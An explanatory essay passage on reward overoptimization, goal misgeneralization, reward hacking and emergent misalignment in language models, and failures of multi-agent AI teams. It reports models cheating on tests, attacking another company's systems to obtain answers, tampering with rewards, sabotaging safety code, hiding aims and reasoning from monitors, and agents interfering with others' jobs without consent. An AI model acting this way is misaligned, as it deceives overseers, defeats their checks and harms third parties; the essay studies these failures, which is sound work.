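When a company trains a language model to be helpful, it can't ask people to grade every practice answer. It usually trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The goal is answers that serve people, the proxy is the reward model's score, the component is the language model, and the overseeing system is the training process. Unlike with the cigarette market, researchers can repeat this process and vary how strongly it optimizes for the proxy.

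### Pushing on a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens to answers as optimization pressure increases. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used their scores as the proxy.

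The study used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

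Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and optimised behaviour, α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the gain turns into a loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting value at d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

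Larger proxy models had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in answer quality to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

The gold score was itself a model's output, so the experiment measured how one model's imitation of another breaks down. It did not measure the gap between the gold score and what people want, and it would have missed any mistake shared by the two models, which had similar designs.

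Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimisation pressure a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million supports only twice the divergence and about 41% more gain. More data therefore helps, but developers who increase the pressure much faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons risk optimising the proxy's errors.

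### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

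*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the similar agent's successes were probably accidental.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues put the reward at random within a region around one corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

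The result doesn't depend on the agent being an inner optimiser, since a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing what the designers wanted. It is easiest to document in programming, where automated tests serve as a proxy for working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects much of the recent evidence. Rogero wrote it for MIRI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, but the measurements come from AI companies and outside evaluators.

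METR, an independent evaluator, found in 2025 that a model cheated on one task in 80% of attempts. The rate did not change when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when they asked for only the methods the designer intended. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions, so a high score on that benchmark was weak evidence of programming skill.

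Hacking rates from different tests are hard to compare because some tests offer many more opportunities to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them for this reason. Within a single test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer models have since overtaken all of these models. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This fits the idea that stronger pressure on a score produces more hacking, but it is only one comparison within one model family. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

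Models also tend to cheat less when cheating is harder and more when the problem itself is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to a word game at six levels of difficulty and found that models cheated less as the answer became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. In *Coding or Cheating* (2026), nearly every model tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the researchers had closed the usual loopholes. The paper attributes these attempts to earlier training in environments that leaked answers, which had taught the models to look for leaks.

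In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to a test they were taking.

### When learning to cheat spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can start misbehaving in other ways. They gave a model information about possible cheats, then trained it in real programming environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and undermine monitoring, although the training had never rewarded either. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in ordinary conversation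 but not in more complex tasks.

The most effective remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach the model to break rules in general.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Runs that learned to cheat had average misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while inoculated runs scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another group's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so whether it works may depend on the model or the setting.

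Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then defended that view in interviews and debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents, so the interviews had been a poor proxy for how the model would respond to later training.

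A model that learns to cheat in training doesn't always start misbehaving in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments but showed little other change.

The largest test so far produced a result between these. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. They called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack. But Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or high score to pursue, and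 the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

The experiments described so far concern one model and its score. Companies also run teams of AI *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. A team can fail even if each agent does its own job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents using the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

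A group of agents couldn't meet both the safety target and the cost target. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues were therefore measuring how each group balanced safety against cost.

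With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's team scored only 3 points below its single agent, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below theirs. So a single agent's results, or a team's results on another task, are a poor guide to how a team will behave.

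On the sepsis task, much of the problem was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. On the recommender task it removed only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned team structures at random, but not the behaviours, so the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

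Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams up to the single agent's level, and it helped most models with the recommender. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but draw on the same resource. It compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the teams could exchange messages.

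| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team | A remedy that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Giving every agent the priority order |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
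| Group orders and bookings | One person's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The teams failed for different reasons in each task. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped with these orders. When failed Opus 5 orders were rerun, 46% succeeded with no change, 47% with one agent in charge, and 73% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

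More communication wasn't always better. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. With the stricter instructions, their success rate rose to 95%. This was higher than the coordinator's rate, but the coordinator had not received those instructions.

The group's total score also did not account for interference with other people's jobs. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an overseer who looked only at the total would have favoured the interference.

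These teams resemble a company that does badly even though each department meets its own targets. They are less like a tumour, because no agent multiplied or gained a larger share of the team by neglecting the common task. Better rules and clearly assigned responsibilities could therefore fix much of the problem without changing the models.

### Is evolution evidence about AI?

People who expect trained systems to develop unintended aims often point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people pursue other things. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison and note that a proxy such as food gives more frequent feedback than reproductive success.

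The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued against comparing AI training to evolution in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution shaped adult behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and reward circuits. Each brain then learned from its own experience. Training repeatedly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, so Pope thinks it is better compared to one person's learning. On his view, people today like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, and the lesson for developers is to be careful about what they reward.

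Pope and Nora Belrose added in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can examine and change every part of a model, and test it in as many situations as they like. They can also return to an earlier copy or train again. Evolution has no means of inspecting a brain, and no one can rerun the 20th century without cigarettes. A court case brought the tobacco companies' internal documents together only decades after they were written, whereas a developer can read a model's output the day it is produced.

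Pope seems right that evolution is weak evidence about how often training goes wrong, because it is a single case with a very different mechanism. But the concern doesn't depend on evolution. In CoinRun, training changed the agent directly and the reward was correct, yet the agent learned to go to the wrong place. Pope's preferred comparison, learning from reward within one lifetime, isn't entirely reassuring either, because that is also how people become addicted to nicotine.

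The effect of changing 2% of the training levels in CoinRun suggests that careful rewards would prevent much of the trouble, but this is hard to achieve at the scale of frontier models. Qi and colleagues write that reward hacking is very difficult to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve.

Inspecting models during training can help developers catch reward hacking early. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found early signs of it about 40 training steps before it became frequent, which could give developers time to repair the reward. But developers can still miss the problem. According to Rogero, OpenAI models exploited an internal system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 revealed the problem. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that models write down before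 acting, but training a model to satisfy the monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

Rerunning has limits too. Restoring an earlier copy of a model doesn't undo an attack it made on another company. And if a developer keeps retraining until a model passes a safety test, the developer is optimizing for another proxy. Some of the models that pass may be safe, but others may have faults the test can't detect.

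### Imperfect signals and lasting aims

AI training clearly shares two features with the biological and corporate cases. It relies on imperfect signals, and it searches hard for whatever raises them. The reward-model and programming experiments show this directly, so the claim does not depend on an analogy with rats or tumours.

Unwanted traits can also spread from one model to the next. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to produce a "nerdy" personality, but the reward also happened to favour answers mentioning goblins. The company then used some of the resulting answers to train later models, several of which mentioned goblins excessively. This spread is closer to inheritance than anything in an ordinary training run, although the developers still controlled which answers they reused.

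Showing that a model has lasting aims of its own requires separate evidence. A tumour that no longer needs a hormone keeps growing because its cells copy themselves. A model that stops earning reward has no such means of persisting, and further training will tend to change it unless it can somehow resist.

So far, the evidence is stronger for models that pursue the score itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what OpenAI's o3 did when the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. Hacker-Opus also misbehaved mainly when there was a score to gain. In this respect, both models resemble Hanoi's tail sellers, who had no use for tails once the bounty ended, more than they resemble a hormone-independent tumour.

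MacDiarmid and colleagues' results are the main evidence to the contrary, because sabotaging safety research and hiding aims could serve a goal that outlasts any one task. Qi and colleagues looked for such a goal in Hacker-Opus and didn't find one. But they warn that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned, so those tests could also miss a lasting goal.
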